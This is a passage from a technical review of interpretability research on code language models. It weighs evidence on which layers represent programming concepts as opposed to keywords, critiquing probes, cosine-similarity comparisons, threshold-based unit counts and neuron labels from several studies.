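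*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* has the best controlled comparison across layers. It used only programs of 200 to 800 characters, subtracted the average vector, and compared pairs of solutions to the same problem in two languages with mismatched pairs. The gap in mean cosine similarity between matched and mismatched pairs was largest at intermediate to late depth. This supports the middle-layer view better than raw similarity does, although "intermediate to late" fits Qwen's band more easily than Llama's.

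*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled version of the renaming test. Probes were trained to recognise a variable's role, such as adding up a total or keeping the best value found so far. In five models, including Llama-3.1-8B, each variable with a given role was compared with a similar one without it. Before renaming, the probes ranked the variable with the role higher about 89% of the time. Giving the variables neutral names lowered this by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points, while a classifier that used only the names fell from 60% to 49%, no better than guessing.

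Information about what a variable does therefore survives the loss of its name. But Vasson and colleagues changed only that variable's name, leaving other names and comments in place. They also averaged over four layers per model, so the result does not show whether this information is strongest in the middle layers.

### Problem tags and test results

Probes for what a program is about, or whether it works, avoid the difficulties with cosines. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* used solutions to programming competition problems, which are tagged by topic or method, such as geometry or dynamic programming. A linear classifier predicted these tags from each program's average vector. In CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, it did best at a relative depth of 0.5 to 0.6, and its score gradually declined in later layers. In StarEncoder, the scores were lower overall, and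 the curve was flatter and peaked later.

This is more direct evidence of a rise and fall than the U-shaped syntax curve, because the tags describe the problem instead of the grammar. However, lexical clues can still help predict the tags. For example, a program that calls a square-root function is more likely to be about geometry. The study does not compare its probe with a classifier that sees only the tokens.

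A second probe in the study identified the programming language almost perfectly at nearly every layer of all three models. The middle layers therefore retain information about the language, even though Yin and colleagues call their concept layers "language-agnostic". The two results are compatible because similar solutions can be close together in a layer that also encodes which language each one uses. In the sorting example, the Python and Java vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.995, but a classifier could still separate them by checking whether the second number is above 1.5.

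Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, found a similar curve for properties that depend on running the code. They studied two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, working as agents that edit real software over dozens of steps. As the agents worked, the researchers recorded the models' vectors and trained linear probes to predict four things about the current version of the program:

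- whether it parses or compiles
- whether it passes the whole test suite
- whether it fails fewer tests than at the start
- whether it fails a test that it used to pass

The probes for the last three properties were weakest at layer 1, best at an intermediate layer and slightly worse at the final layer. At the best layer, the probe for passing the whole test suite ranked a correct version above an incorrect one up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The pattern was less consistent for parsing, partly because more than 92% of the versions in one of the two benchmarks parsed correctly.

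No keyword shows whether a program passes its tests, so recognising tokens in the code cannot easily explain these results. But an agent runs tests and reads their output, which stays in the model's input, so some of the signal could come from an earlier message that a test failed rather than from the code. Silva and colleagues also probed only layers 1, 11, 21, 31 and 40, so the peak could be anywhere from about a quarter to four-fifths of the way through the model.

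### A steady rise in the same model

The most serious counter-evidence concerns Llama-3.1-8B itself. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 581 code snippets, each available in seven languages. They also averaged token vectors and computed cosines, but they gave later tokens more weight and scored the result differently. For each pair of languages, a snippet counts as aligned only if it is more similar to its own translation than either of the two is to any other snippet in the opposite language. The similarity of a match must therefore exceed that of 1,160 mismatched pairs, so a component common to all the vectors cannot produce a high score by itself.

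Alignment rose through nearly all the layers instead of peaking at layers 8 to 15, and reached about 0.9 on average near the end. It dipped only near the bottom and just before the final layer. CodeLlama-7B showed the same pattern with lower scores.

This result is hard to reconcile with another from Yin and colleagues, who used the averaged vectors to detect pairs of programs with the same function. That task also requires unrelated programs to score lower than matching ones, and performance peaked at layer 9 in Llama and layer 38 in Qwen. One possible reason is that Yin and colleagues applied a single cut-off to all pairs, while Kargaran and colleagues only checked which pair ranked highest. If some programs are similar to almost every other program in the later layers, they would cause errors with a single cut-off but might still be most similar to their own translations.

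The late rise may also depend on the choice of programs. Those in Kargaran and colleagues' collection have the same structure and variable names in every language, and usually the same comments. A late layer could match two versions of a program by these names without representing what the program does. Repeating the ranking with different variable names in each language and no comments would show how much of the late rise depends on shared text.

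## The case that no single boundary exists

Several of the conflicting results could be correct at once if concepts have no fixed place in code models. On this view, their depth varies with the model, the construct and the property being measured, and information about the tokens themselves never disappears. Yin and colleagues' bands already suggested this, because they did not overlap in relative depth, but the study could not show what shifted them. Wilam designed the July 2026 study *What, Where, and How* to separate the effect of the model from that of the programming language.

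### Two languages in two models

Wilam compared Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on 58 Python and 57 Rust constructs. If concepts appear at different layers in the two models but at the same layers in both languages, their location depends on the model.

For each construct, Wilam generated prompts that all contain it but otherwise differ. For example, the Python `for` loops go through a list, a dictionary or a range, with 50 prompts for each. Wilam recorded the feed-forward output at the last token and counted a unit as active if its value was above 0.5 or below −0.5. The construct's set consists of the units active on all its prompts. The main measure is the concept fraction, the share of this set that is not active when a prompt contains only the construct's keyword.

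| Model | Language | Layer with the highest concept fraction | Relative depth | Mean concept fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 28 layers | Python | about 19 | 0.68 | 0.074 |
| Qwen, 28 layers | Rust | about 17 | 0.61 | 0.215 |
| DeepSeek, 32 layers | Python | 6–7 | 0.19–0.22 | 0.097 |
| DeepSeek, 32 layers | Rust | 6–7 | 0.19–0.22 | 0.201 |

Within each model, the peak is at nearly the same depth for both languages, but it is in the second half of Qwen's layers and the first quarter of DeepSeek's. Wilam puts the gap between the two models' peaks at 12 to 13 layers for both languages. The rounded layer numbers give a gap of 10 to 11 layers for Rust, which is still a difference of about 0.4 in relative depth.

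DeepSeek's peak fits neither of the other two views. We would expect more concept units towards the output under Haider and colleagues' account, and Yin and colleagues' earliest band starts at 0.25. However, the peak only marks where the active units best distinguish a construct from its keyword, and does not show where the model does most of its processing of the construct.

The two models agree more closely on which constructs have dedicated units. Wilam ranked the constructs by concept fraction in each model. The rank correlation between the models was 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. Wilam concludes that the prediction task determines which constructs get dedicated units and the model determines where those units are.

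The averages for three groups of constructs show what the agreement consists of:

| Group | Python, Qwen | Python, DeepSeek | Rust, Qwen | Rust, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords without a nested body, such as `import` | 0.314 | 0.144 | 0.294 | 0.264 |
| Other syntactic constructs, such as `if` | 0.090 | 0.151 | 0.222 | 0.213 |
| Built-in objects | 0.024 | 0.060 | 0.200 | 0.185 |

In Python, the 34 built-in objects score much lower than the 24 syntactic constructs in both models. This difference alone could produce the whole Python correlation. If both rankings placed every built-in below every syntactic construct but were otherwise unrelated, the expected correlation would be 0.73, higher than the one Wilam found. In Rust, the two groups' scores are much closer, so the correlation of 0.673 is better evidence that the models rank individual constructs similarly.

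### Differences between Rust and Python

The mean concept fraction is 2.91 times as high in Rust as in Python for Qwen, and 2.07 times as high for DeepSeek. Much of this difference also comes from Python's built-ins. Without the built-in objects of either language, the ratios fall to about 1.7 and 1.5.

The largest increases are for `return` (7.2 times), `for` (5.1) and `if` (4.4), but Python's `import` scores higher than Rust's `use`. Wilam attributes the increases to Rust's stricter syntax, which makes these words less ambiguous. That explanation is doubtful for the keyword `for`, because Rust also uses it outside loops, as in `impl Display for Point`. The increases may instead arise because real Rust constructs contain more braces and other punctuation, so a prompt with the construct differs more from one with only the keyword.

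Wilam also checked whether the same units respond in both languages, by pairing seven constructs that have similar roles, such as Python's `def` and Rust's `fn`. Among units that respond to the construct but not to the keyword alone, an average of 38.7% were shared between the languages in DeepSeek, compared with 19.9% in Qwen. Iteration had the highest share in both models (52.5% and 34.0%) and function definition the lowest (14.9% and 3.8%). A layer can therefore be fairly language-independent for loops but much less so for function definitions.

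One grouping in Qwen has no obvious basis in the text. At layer 14, nine Rust names connected with types, including `Copy`, `Option` and `Enum`, have similar sets of units. Their average pairwise overlap is 0.535 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.112 for random groups of nine. Wilam did not detect this cluster in DeepSeek. The result suggests that some abstract groupings form before Qwen's peak at layer 17. However, Wilam found the candidate groups by clustering the same data, which makes a high overlap more likely.

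### How the sets grow

The concept fraction does not show how many units respond to a construct, so Wilam also counted the units in each set, layer by layer. This comparison covers six Python constructs without a nested body: `assert`, `break`, `continue`, `pass` and two forms of `import`. In Qwen, the sets were suddenly large at layers 2 and 3. In DeepSeek, they were nearly empty until layers 10 to 12 and then grew smoothly. A score that compares early layers with late ones was 0.73 to 0.90 in Qwen and 0.05 to 0.11 in DeepSeek. In the small sparse model that Wilam had studied in *CSP-Atlas*, the sets for the same six constructs grew and then shrank.

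These counts make DeepSeek's early peak harder to trust. At least for the six constructs, the sets at layers 6 and 7 are almost empty, so a single unit can change the concept fraction a lot. If three units respond to a construct and one of them is inactive for the keyword alone, the fraction is 0.33, more than three times DeepSeek's average for Python.

In Qwen's late layers, nearly every unit counts as active. Wilam treats this as saturation rather than a real peak. But it could mean that the threshold is measuring how large the activations are.

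### One threshold for every layer

Consider a unit that is always three times as active for a construct as for its keyword. Whether it counts as a concept unit depends on the general size of the activations in its layer:

| Size of the layer's activations | Value with the construct | Value with the keyword only | Classification at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.3 | 0.1 | inactive |
| 2 times | 0.6 | 0.2 | active for the construct only |
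| 10 times | 3 | 1 | active for both |

Activation size does vary in this way. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes how activations grow systematically from layer to layer in language models. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found large differences between model families in the residual stream at the first layer, with especially high values in StarCoder and Pythia. Both papers looked at the residual stream, whereas Wilam measured what the feed-forward step adds to it, so these results make the problem likely but do not prove it.

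A size effect would also explain why the peak stays in place when the language changes, which is Wilam's main evidence that the model determines the location. The overall size of activations probably depends much more on the model than on whether the input is Python or Rust, so both languages would cross the threshold at about the same layers regardless of where the concepts are.

In the earlier *CSP-Atlas*, Wilam justified using a threshold by pointing out that most units in the sparse model output exactly zero. Few values are exactly zero in Qwen and DeepSeek, so a threshold there could be an arbitrary cut through a continuous range.

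The peaks also depend on a single setting, since differences between constructs appeared only at the highest of Wilam's three thresholds. No layer of Qwen stood out in the linear probes, which need no threshold.

Setting the threshold separately for each layer, such as by counting only the most active 5% of its units, would largely remove the effect of activation size. Wilam has released the code and data in *Atlas2x2*, under the GitHub account piotrwilam, which makes this easier to test. The released files list the active units at the three thresholds but not the original activations, so testing a new threshold would mean running the models again. The original extraction took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

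Even if the gap between the models is real, comparing two models cannot show what causes it. As Wilam notes, they differ in training data, architecture, course of training and random starting values. Wilam also argues that the models differ consistently on several measures, with Qwen processing constructs late and abruptly and DeepSeek early and gradually. But with two models, any two measures on which they differ will appear to be related. Wilam proposes testing a third model. If the measures are related, it should have an early peak, gradual growth and more sharing between languages, or the opposite of all three.

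The study is a single-author preprint. Its 39 automated tests check that the released data reproduce the published numbers, which can catch calculation errors but not a problem with the threshold.

### Different properties peak at different layers

Better evidence that the best layer depends on the property comes from an older study with more models. Karmakar and Robbes (2023), in *INSPECT*, trained linear probes for 15 properties of Java code, with 10,000 examples each, at every layer of eight code models and BERT. The models have 6 or 12 layers. Averaged over the models, accuracy was highest at these depths:

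| Depth | What the probe had to recognise |
|---|---|
| Layer 1 | the category of a keyword, operator or symbol |
| First half | the length of the code; a misspelled type name |
| Just before the middle | the number of loops, branches and similar structures; two measures of complexity; a comparison operator replaced by an assignment |
| Middle | the number of different variables; the depth of indentation; a keyword replaced by a random one |
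| Late | two neighbouring tokens swapped; a name replaced by another from the same code; a keyword replaced by a similar one |

The order roughly matches the idea that tokens come first, structure next and meaning last, but scores for a misspelled type and a swapped name peak at quite different depths, although both are errors in a single token. The best layer also varied by model. CodeReviewer and CodeBERTa generally did best at their last layer, while UniXcoder did best at layer 8 and had isolated high scores at layers 2 and 12.

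The keyword test is demanding because the probe must classify keywords it has not seen. For example, it might learn the category of basic types from `int` and `double`, then have to recognise `float`. The best model reached 79.2%, compared with 54.0% for BERT and 10% by chance. Performance peaked at layer 1 on average, so even the first layer seems to group related keywords together.

However, the keyword probe reads the vector of the keyword itself, while the other probes read a single summary token that represents the whole input. Attention first has to bring the relevant information to that token, so some of the later peaks may only reflect how many layers this takes. The evidence for the late layers is also weak because the models did poorly on the three tests behind it. The best scores were between 65.0% and 71.2%, where chance is 50%, and several models barely exceeded 50% on at least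 one test. Karmakar and Robbes warn against reading too much into the pattern. They also left out models that only read from left to right, like Qwen and DeepSeek, because those they tried performed poorly.

The choice of token matters in newer models too. Vasson and colleagues compared programs with edited versions in which a variable no longer had its original role. At the second of the four layers they examined in each model, a probe applied at the variable's name chose the original version in 50% to 59% of cases, depending on the model. A probe applied at the end of the statement, at the same layer, did so in 79% to 92% of cases. The name often comes before the expression that determines the variable's role, and these models cannot use later tokens. Probing the wrong token could therefore make a layer appear to lack a concept that it represents a few tokens later.

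Vasson and colleagues also found large differences between languages. Their probes for variables that step through a predictable sequence, such as loop counters, scored 0.972 in Python but only 0.682 in JavaScript, on a ranking measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

However, Silva and colleagues found the rise and fall in both of their models, so properties that depend on a program's behaviour may have a more consistent location than individual constructs do.

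### Token information in the later layers

Sharma and colleagues found that information about the tokens remained strong at the last layer of CodeBERT, where the members of about a third of the clusters still shared a prefix. This information should fade with depth if the layers simply moved from tokens to concepts. Their results for the other two models show that how much of it remains depends heavily on the model.

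They used k-means clustering, which places 350 centres among the token vectors and assigns each vector to the nearest one. A cluster aligns with a syntactic category under the same 90% rule that Dalvi and colleagues used for BERT. The published alignment scores are the average of two shares:

score = ½ × (aligned clusters / all clusters + categories found / all categories)

The second share matters because a model could otherwise score highly by producing many clusters for one common category, such as variable names.

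| Model | Clusters with a shared prefix | Clusters with a shared suffix | Aligned clusters, out of 350 | Categories found | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 32.9% | 30.6% | 328 | 50.0% | 0.719 |
| UniXcoder | 10.6% | 9.1% | 96 | 6.9% | 0.172 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 26.0% | 20.6% | 274 | 27.8% | 0.530 |

The figures for CodeBERT and UniXcoder come from their final layers. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, the prefix and suffix figures come from layer 12 and the syntactic ones from layer 27, so they describe different parts of the model.

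CodeBERT and UniXcoder both have 12 layers and 125 million parameters, but 32.9% of the clusters in CodeBERT's last layer are based on a common prefix, compared with 10.6% in UniXcoder's. This is probably partly because the two models had different training tasks. After Sharma and colleagues trained both models to identify programming languages, the share fell to 12.3% in CodeBERT but rose to 22.6% in UniXcoder. Training UniXcoder to label syntax-tree nodes raised it to 32.3%. The contents of the last layer therefore depend heavily on the most recent training task.

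With very frequent tokens such as `int` removed, these clusters mostly concern names and provide little evidence about keyword detectors in the last layers.

Research on English suggests that the influence of wording similarly persists across layers. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared a sentence with a paraphrase and with a third sentence that used nearly the same words but meant something different. A layer passed if its representations of the sentence and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to that of the third sentence. Failures became less common in the upper layers of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 but occurred at every depth.

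A linear probe for token identity did best in the first layers and worst around the middle, then partly recovered before declining again near the output. The middle layers were no better at representing meaning, since performance on several tests, including classification and retrieval, also dipped at a relative depth of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. This weakens Yin and colleagues' definition of a concept layer because, at least in English models, a layer can lose information about tokens without gaining information about meaning.

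Linear probes may also exaggerate the loss. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) tested 25 language models and found that a word's identity was prominent in early layers and became increasingly non-linear in deeper layers. A linear probe would then score lower even if the layer still contained the information. Grammatical endings, such as the "-ed" in "walked", remained easy to read at every layer.

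In code models, some language-specific detail also returns near the output. Kargaran and colleagues found that most units specific to certain languages were in the bottom layers, but units exclusive to one programming language tended to be near the top. This fits the middle-layer view as well.

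## Does a unit respond to the concept or to its keyword?

The dispute over depth depends first on what the units in later layers detect. The loop key in layer 31 of PolyCoder is active on lines with `for` and `while`, so it could be detecting iteration or only those two words. If it detects only the words, it is a lexical detector close to the output, where Haider and colleagues expect concepts. If enough keys that detect only keywords were labelled as concepts, the later layers would look more abstract than they are.

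### The loop key and the image key

The three triggers that Haider and colleagues print for the loop key are `for (Element mb : members) {`, `while (mc.find()) {` and `i < constructorBean.parameterTypes.size(); i++) {`. The last one is evidently the end of a `for` header with its beginning missing. All three end in a closing parenthesis and an opening brace, as do `if` headers and many method declarations in Java. At least three kinds of detector would therefore be active on them:

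| Java fragment | Detector of `for` or `while` | Detector of `) {` | Detector of iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| `while (mc.find()) {` | active | active | active |
| `if (mc.find()) {` | inactive | active | inactive |
| `log.info("wait for it");` | active | inactive | inactive |
| `members.removeIf(f);` | inactive | inactive | active |

The method `removeIf` goes through a collection and deletes the elements that meet a condition, so it iterates without a loop keyword.

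Haider and colleagues chose the printed lines to illustrate the main pattern among all 50 triggers. If the unit detected `) {`, its top 50 would probably include many `if` headers, so that explanation is unlikely. The two keywords are harder to rule out because nearly every loop in ordinary Java contains one of them. Even if all 50 triggers were loops, they would fit a detector of the words as well as a detector of iteration.

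The image key in layer 26 of CodeGen-Mono is a better candidate for a concept. Its printed triggers contain `rgb`, `pic` and "photo", with no token in common. But these words all relate to images, and a key could group them without any information about what the code does. The unprinted key that was active on an array from 0 to 255 is more convincing, because Haider and colleagues report that the line did not mention images. However, 255 is common in image code, so the number could be one of the key's cues. Testing the key on a line with the network mask `255.255.255.0` would help to separate the two explanations, since a number detector should be active on it and an image detector should not.

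### What the top triggers leave out

A label that fits a key's top 50 triggers may not fit its weaker responses, because those triggers cover a tiny part of the key's activity. The Python files contain about 1.5 million lines with an average of 15.5 tokens each. If every prefix of a line counts as one input, only about one input in 460,000 is in the top 50. Keys are active far more often than that. In Geva and colleagues' model of English, a typical input activated 10% to 50% of the keys in a layer, so the average key must have been active on a similar share of inputs.

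The pattern a unit seems to respond to can also depend on the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) examined individual units in BERT's final layer. Many units seemed to respond to a single simple concept when judged by the sentences that activated them most in one dataset, but sentences from another dataset showed a different pattern. The units averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across four datasets, according to the 2023 survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers*.

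The same thing could happen in code. If a key responds to both images and raw bytes, its top triggers may all concern images in a collection with many image-processing projects, but bytes in a collection of networking projects. Haider and colleagues took their Python files from only 50 repositories, so a few projects could easily shape a list of triggers. The key labelled "loss" in layer 32 may be an example. The names in its triggers, such as `g_vggloss` and `sr_factor`, are typical of programs that generate or enlarge images, so the common theme could be image processing rather than loss.

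Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing units on several datasets. This is easy to do with PolyCoder, because Haider and colleagues ran Python, Go and Java files through the same keys. If the loop key in Java also responds to loops in Go and Python, its label becomes more credible, although the key could still be responding to the keyword `for`, which all three languages share.

Units that detect a single token may be less vulnerable to this problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues this for units that promote one particular next token, which should behave consistently whatever the context. The top inputs for each unit came from at least two parts of The Pile, a varied text collection. The supporting evidence is limited, and the study did not examine weaker activations. If the argument is right, labels such as "images" need more checking than labels such as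 "keyword `frame`".

Later tests of neuron explanations checked whether a neuron is ever active without the concept or inactive when the concept is present. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) treated an explanation as a claim that a neuron is active on all inputs that refer to the concept and on no others. They tested explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model of English. Even the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates.

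A list of triggers cannot show how often a unit stays inactive when it should respond. To measure this, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write ten new texts that resembled a unit's triggers. For a unit that was active on text about watermelons, the new texts also mentioned watermelons. The units were features that a separate network had found in Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with highly interpretable triggers, 82 (6%) responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 responded to at most a fifth.

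Flaws in the new texts did not cause most of these failures. People rated 79% of 62 texts that had failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from the real triggers, and gave the same rating to 83% of real triggers. The share of unreliable features could be higher than 6%, because Tian and colleagues excluded almost 80% of the features they sampled, including rare ones and those that stopped responding to shortened text.

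### Keys with several meanings

Some keys have no single concept to find. Haider and colleagues print three polysemantic keys from CodeGen-Mono:

| Layer | What the three printed triggers do |
|---|---|
| 18 | read labels from a buffer with `np.frombuffer`; convert angles with `np.asarray`; fill an array with `array_frombytes` |
| 29 | read data from a buffer with `np.frombuffer`; describe the dimensions of an image in a comment; begin the test class `EditProfileViewTest` |
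| 30 | add 1 minus the array `self.env.dones` to a total; round coordinates to whole numbers; set the shape of the variable `logvar` |

The key in layer 29 is the clearest case, since a test class for a profile page has nothing obvious to do with image data. The key in layer 18 is more debatable because all three of its triggers turn data into arrays, so another reader might have labelled it "creating arrays". Haider and colleagues gave a similar label, "declarations with arrays", to a key in PolyCoder whose triggers call `np.array`, `np.zeros` and `tf.constant`. Whether a key counts as a concept key or a polysemantic key therefore depends partly on the reader.

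All three examples come from layer 18 or later, where concept keys should be common. Haider and colleagues do not report how many of the keys they read were polysemantic, so the proportion of later keys with a clear concept is unknown.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to separate such mixed meanings. An autoencoder takes a vector x from the model, converts it into a longer list of features h, and rebuilds the vector from them:

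h = ReLU(x·E + b)

x ≈ h·D + c

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the tables E and D and the offsets b and c to rebuild x accurately while keeping most features at zero. If one key responds to both loops and comments, the autoencoder will ideally produce a separate feature for each. Its equations are nearly the same as the feed-forward layer's, with E as the keys and D as the values. But the autoencoder is not part of the language model, so its features may not correspond to anything the model computes separately.

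Ye and colleagues compared keys and autoencoder features from the middle of Gemma-2-2B. They randomly chose 50 of each and also included 50 features from a transcoder, a related network that predicts the feed-forward layer's output from its input. One of the researchers read the top ten texts for each unit without knowing where the unit came from.

| Type of unit | Superficial | Conceptual | No clear pattern |
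|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward key | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder feature | 16 | 11 | 23 |

"Superficial" means a response to something like a particular word, punctuation or digits, and "conceptual" means a response to a topic or another property that spans several tokens. Only 14 of the 50 keys had a clear pattern, and these split almost evenly between the two categories. With one annotator and so few readable units, small differences in the table mean little.

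In an automated test, a language model summarised what activated each unit, then used the summary to predict which new texts would activate it. A perfect score was 1. Autoencoder features scored 0.78. Keys scored 0.71, only slightly higher than the 0.68 for keys from a model with random weights. These results are for English, but they suggest that the clearly labelled keys published as examples may be a small minority of the keys in a layer.

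### Checker prompts

Wilam's *CSP-Atlas*, from May 2026, takes the opposite approach. It starts with a construct and finds the units that respond to it, then removes those that also respond to its keyword alone. Wilam used a small Python model with eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, that OpenAI released in 2025. The units are the 2,048 entries of the vector that the feed-forward step writes at each layer.

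Wilam generated 63,800 prompts that combine node types, such as a `for` loop, with built-in objects, such as `print`. Each combination has 50 versions with variable names from different subjects, such as finance and biology. The code sits at the top level in about 40% of the versions and inside a function or method in the rest, sometimes with unrelated code before or after it.

Wilam applied a threshold at the last token, as in the later study of Qwen and DeepSeek, and kept the units that passed it on at least a set percentage of the 50 versions, with 80% as the strictest setting. The set for a `for` loop contains the units kept for every built-in object combined with the loop. This removes units that respond to a particular object or variable name. If each combination kept a random half of the units, a unit would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being kept across 20 combinations.

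All 106 constructs kept at least one unit at every combination of threshold and percentage. Wilam treats this as evidence of dedicated circuitry for every construct, but a unit that is active on any Python code would survive too. The checker prompts are needed to narrow the sets down. For 24 node types and 34 built-in objects, Wilam wrote 50 prompts each that contain the keyword without the construct, in five forms:

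| Position of the keyword | Example for `break` |
|---|---|
| In a string | `msg = "for break results"` |
| In a comment | `x = 42 # break` |
| In a longer name | `breakdown_count = 5` |
| As a dictionary key | `{"break": True}` |
| In a printed string | `print("break time")` |

The concept fraction is the share of units active for the construct that are not also active for the checker prompts.

### The numbers at layer 5

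The strongest result comes from layer 5, with a threshold of 0.5 and the 80% rule. Wilam added up the units for each group of constructs:

| Group | Units in A | Also in B | In A only | Concept fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 single-statement constructs, such as `break` and `import` | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10/16 = 62.5% |
| 18 constructs with a body or other required parts | 55 | 23 | 32 | 32/55 = 58.2% |
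| 34 built-in objects | 36 | 36 | 0 | 0/36 = 0% |

More than half of the strongly active units for syntactic constructs therefore stayed inactive when only the keyword was present. But single-statement constructs have, on average, fewer than three such units out of 2,048. Reclassifying one unit would change the 62.5% by about six percentage points.

The numbers of shared units also look suspicious because they come to roughly one per construct (6 for 6 constructs, 23 for 18 and 36 for 34). A single unit active on almost every prompt would produce nearly this pattern, because the totals would count it once for each construct. Without it, the fractions would be 10 of 10 and 32 of 37, and the result for built-in objects would depend on just two units. Wilam's released tables list the units for each construct, so this would be easy to check.

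The 0% for built-in objects is partly a result of the method. To find the units for `print`, Wilam kept only those that were active whether `print` appeared in a loop, a condition or a function definition. Wilam acknowledges that this filters out the role `print` plays in each context and leaves mainly the response to its name.

### From layer to layer

Wilam gives the profile across layers at a much lower threshold, 0.001, again with the 80% rule. The figures are concept fractions in percent:

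| Layer | Single-statement constructs | Other syntactic constructs | Built-in objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 23.1 | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 26.9 | 8.4 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 30.4 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 23.4 | 9.7 | 4.4 |
| 7 | 17.6 | 6.1 | 2.6 |

For single-statement constructs, the fraction is 8.1% at layer 0 and near zero at layer 1, then rises to 30.4% at layer 5 and falls to 17.6% at layer 7. From layer 1 onward, this looks like a shift from keywords to constructs, followed by a partial shift back. Layer 0 does not fit this pattern, since it should be at least as lexical as layer 1.

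The 80% rule can make a unit look more specific to the construct than it is. A unit active on 60% of the checker prompts does not enter B, even though the bare keyword often activates it. Requiring activity on only 20% of prompts lowered the average concept fraction for node types from 8.3% to 1.6% at the 0.001 threshold, but made almost no difference at the 0.5 threshold. The problem therefore affects the layer profile more than the unit counts at layer 5.

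It is also doubtful that most feed-forward outputs in this model are exactly zero, which is Wilam's reason for using a threshold. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defines what appears to be the same family of OpenAI models by their mostly zero weights, which do not by themselves make the outputs zero. Under the 20% rule, raising the threshold from 0.001 to 0.1 increased the average concept fraction from 1.6% to 8.5%, so many outputs must be small but not zero.

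Another problem is that Wilam read every prompt at its last token, which differs between the two sets. The checker examples for `break` come in five forms, each with a different ending: a quotation mark, the keyword, a number, a brace or a parenthesis. A real `break` statement ends in `break`, unless other code follows. If the five forms are equally common, a unit that responds to one particular ending can be active on only about a fifth of the checker prompts, so it cannot enter B. It can still enter A if most of the construct's own prompts have that ending, and Wilam's method would then count it as specific to the construct.

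The higher fractions for single-statement constructs may also be partly due to where the prompts end. The statements `break`, `continue` and `pass` consist of the keyword alone, whereas a loop or function definition ends somewhere in its body. Wilam instead attributes the higher fractions to how self-contained the six constructs are. The sets for these six also clustered together at layer 3, although `import` and `break` have unrelated functions.

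### Probes detect a difference at every layer

Wilam later trained probes for 24 constructs on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The probes distinguished the constructs from their checker prompts with 97.6% to 99.7% accuracy at every layer, which gives no sign of a change from keywords to concepts.

Probe accuracy stayed above 97% even for constructs with few or no units of their own under the threshold method. The information must be spread over many weakly active units, which that method ignores. The two methods still partly agreed, since pairs of constructs with similar probes also tended to share units. The correlation across 276 pairs peaked at 0.645, at layer 20.

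The probe's high accuracy at the first layer is compatible with two interpretations. One is that constructs are present from the start, which is plausible because the first attention step can already bring in the tokens next to the keyword. A quotation mark before `break` is usually enough to show that it belongs to a string. The other is that the probe detects superficial differences between the two sets of prompts, such as their last tokens.

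A probe on an untrained network can show how much the prompts alone reveal. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) makes this comparison for OpenCoder-1.5B, a 24-layer model. The new prompts are better matched, with names and surrounding code that follow the frequencies in 253,398 Python files. Wilam also read the activity at the keyword itself, which avoids the problem with the last token.

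With random weights, the median probe reached 65% accuracy on the residual stream and 80% on the feed-forward keys, compared with 50% by chance. An untrained network has learned nothing about Python, so the prompts must differ in ways that a linear classifier can detect without that knowledge. At the first trained checkpoint, after about 4 billion tokens, the median on the residual stream was 99.8%. The differences detectable in an untrained network therefore cannot account for all of Qwen's accuracy, although training could also make other superficial cues easier to detect.

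One such cue is the text just before the keyword. The model processes text from left to right, so at `for` it can use only the preceding text to distinguish a loop from the same word in a string. A line break followed by `for` is strong evidence of a loop, and a unit that detects this sequence passes the checker test without representing iteration. Checker prompts can therefore rule out a detector of the bare word, but not every lexical detector.

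The surrounding code also remained a possible cue. Wilam had intended the share of prompts with any given construct nearby to differ by at most 15 percentage points between the two sets. Of the eight statements checked, including `for` and `while`, each had a largest difference of between 19 and 68 points.

### Different forms of the same construct

To test for iteration itself, one has to change the form and keep the concept. Wilam's data allow a partial test of this. The study scores each of OpenCoder's 147,456 keys by how much more active it is when the keyword has its real role:

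z = (activity − usual activity) / usual spread

score = (average z for the construct) − (average z for the keyword in other roles)

A key with a usual spread of 0.5 that averages 1.5 on loops and 0.5 on other uses of `for` has a score of 2. Wilam took the top 5% of keys for each construct and measured how many of them two constructs share:

| Comparison | Shared top keys | Same construct with different surroundings |
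|---|---|---|
| `for` loop and `for` in a comprehension | 25–27% | 87% |
| Indented `for` loop and `for` loop at the top level | 49% | 84–85% |
| Two random sets of keys | 5% | – |

Loops and comprehensions both iterate, but they share only about a quarter of their top keys. This is well above chance but far below what we would expect if most of these keys detected iteration. The method probably understates the overlap, because when a construct shares its keyword with another construct, on average about 19% of the comparison prompts use the keyword in that other role. Subtracting them removes part of what loops and comprehensions have in common.

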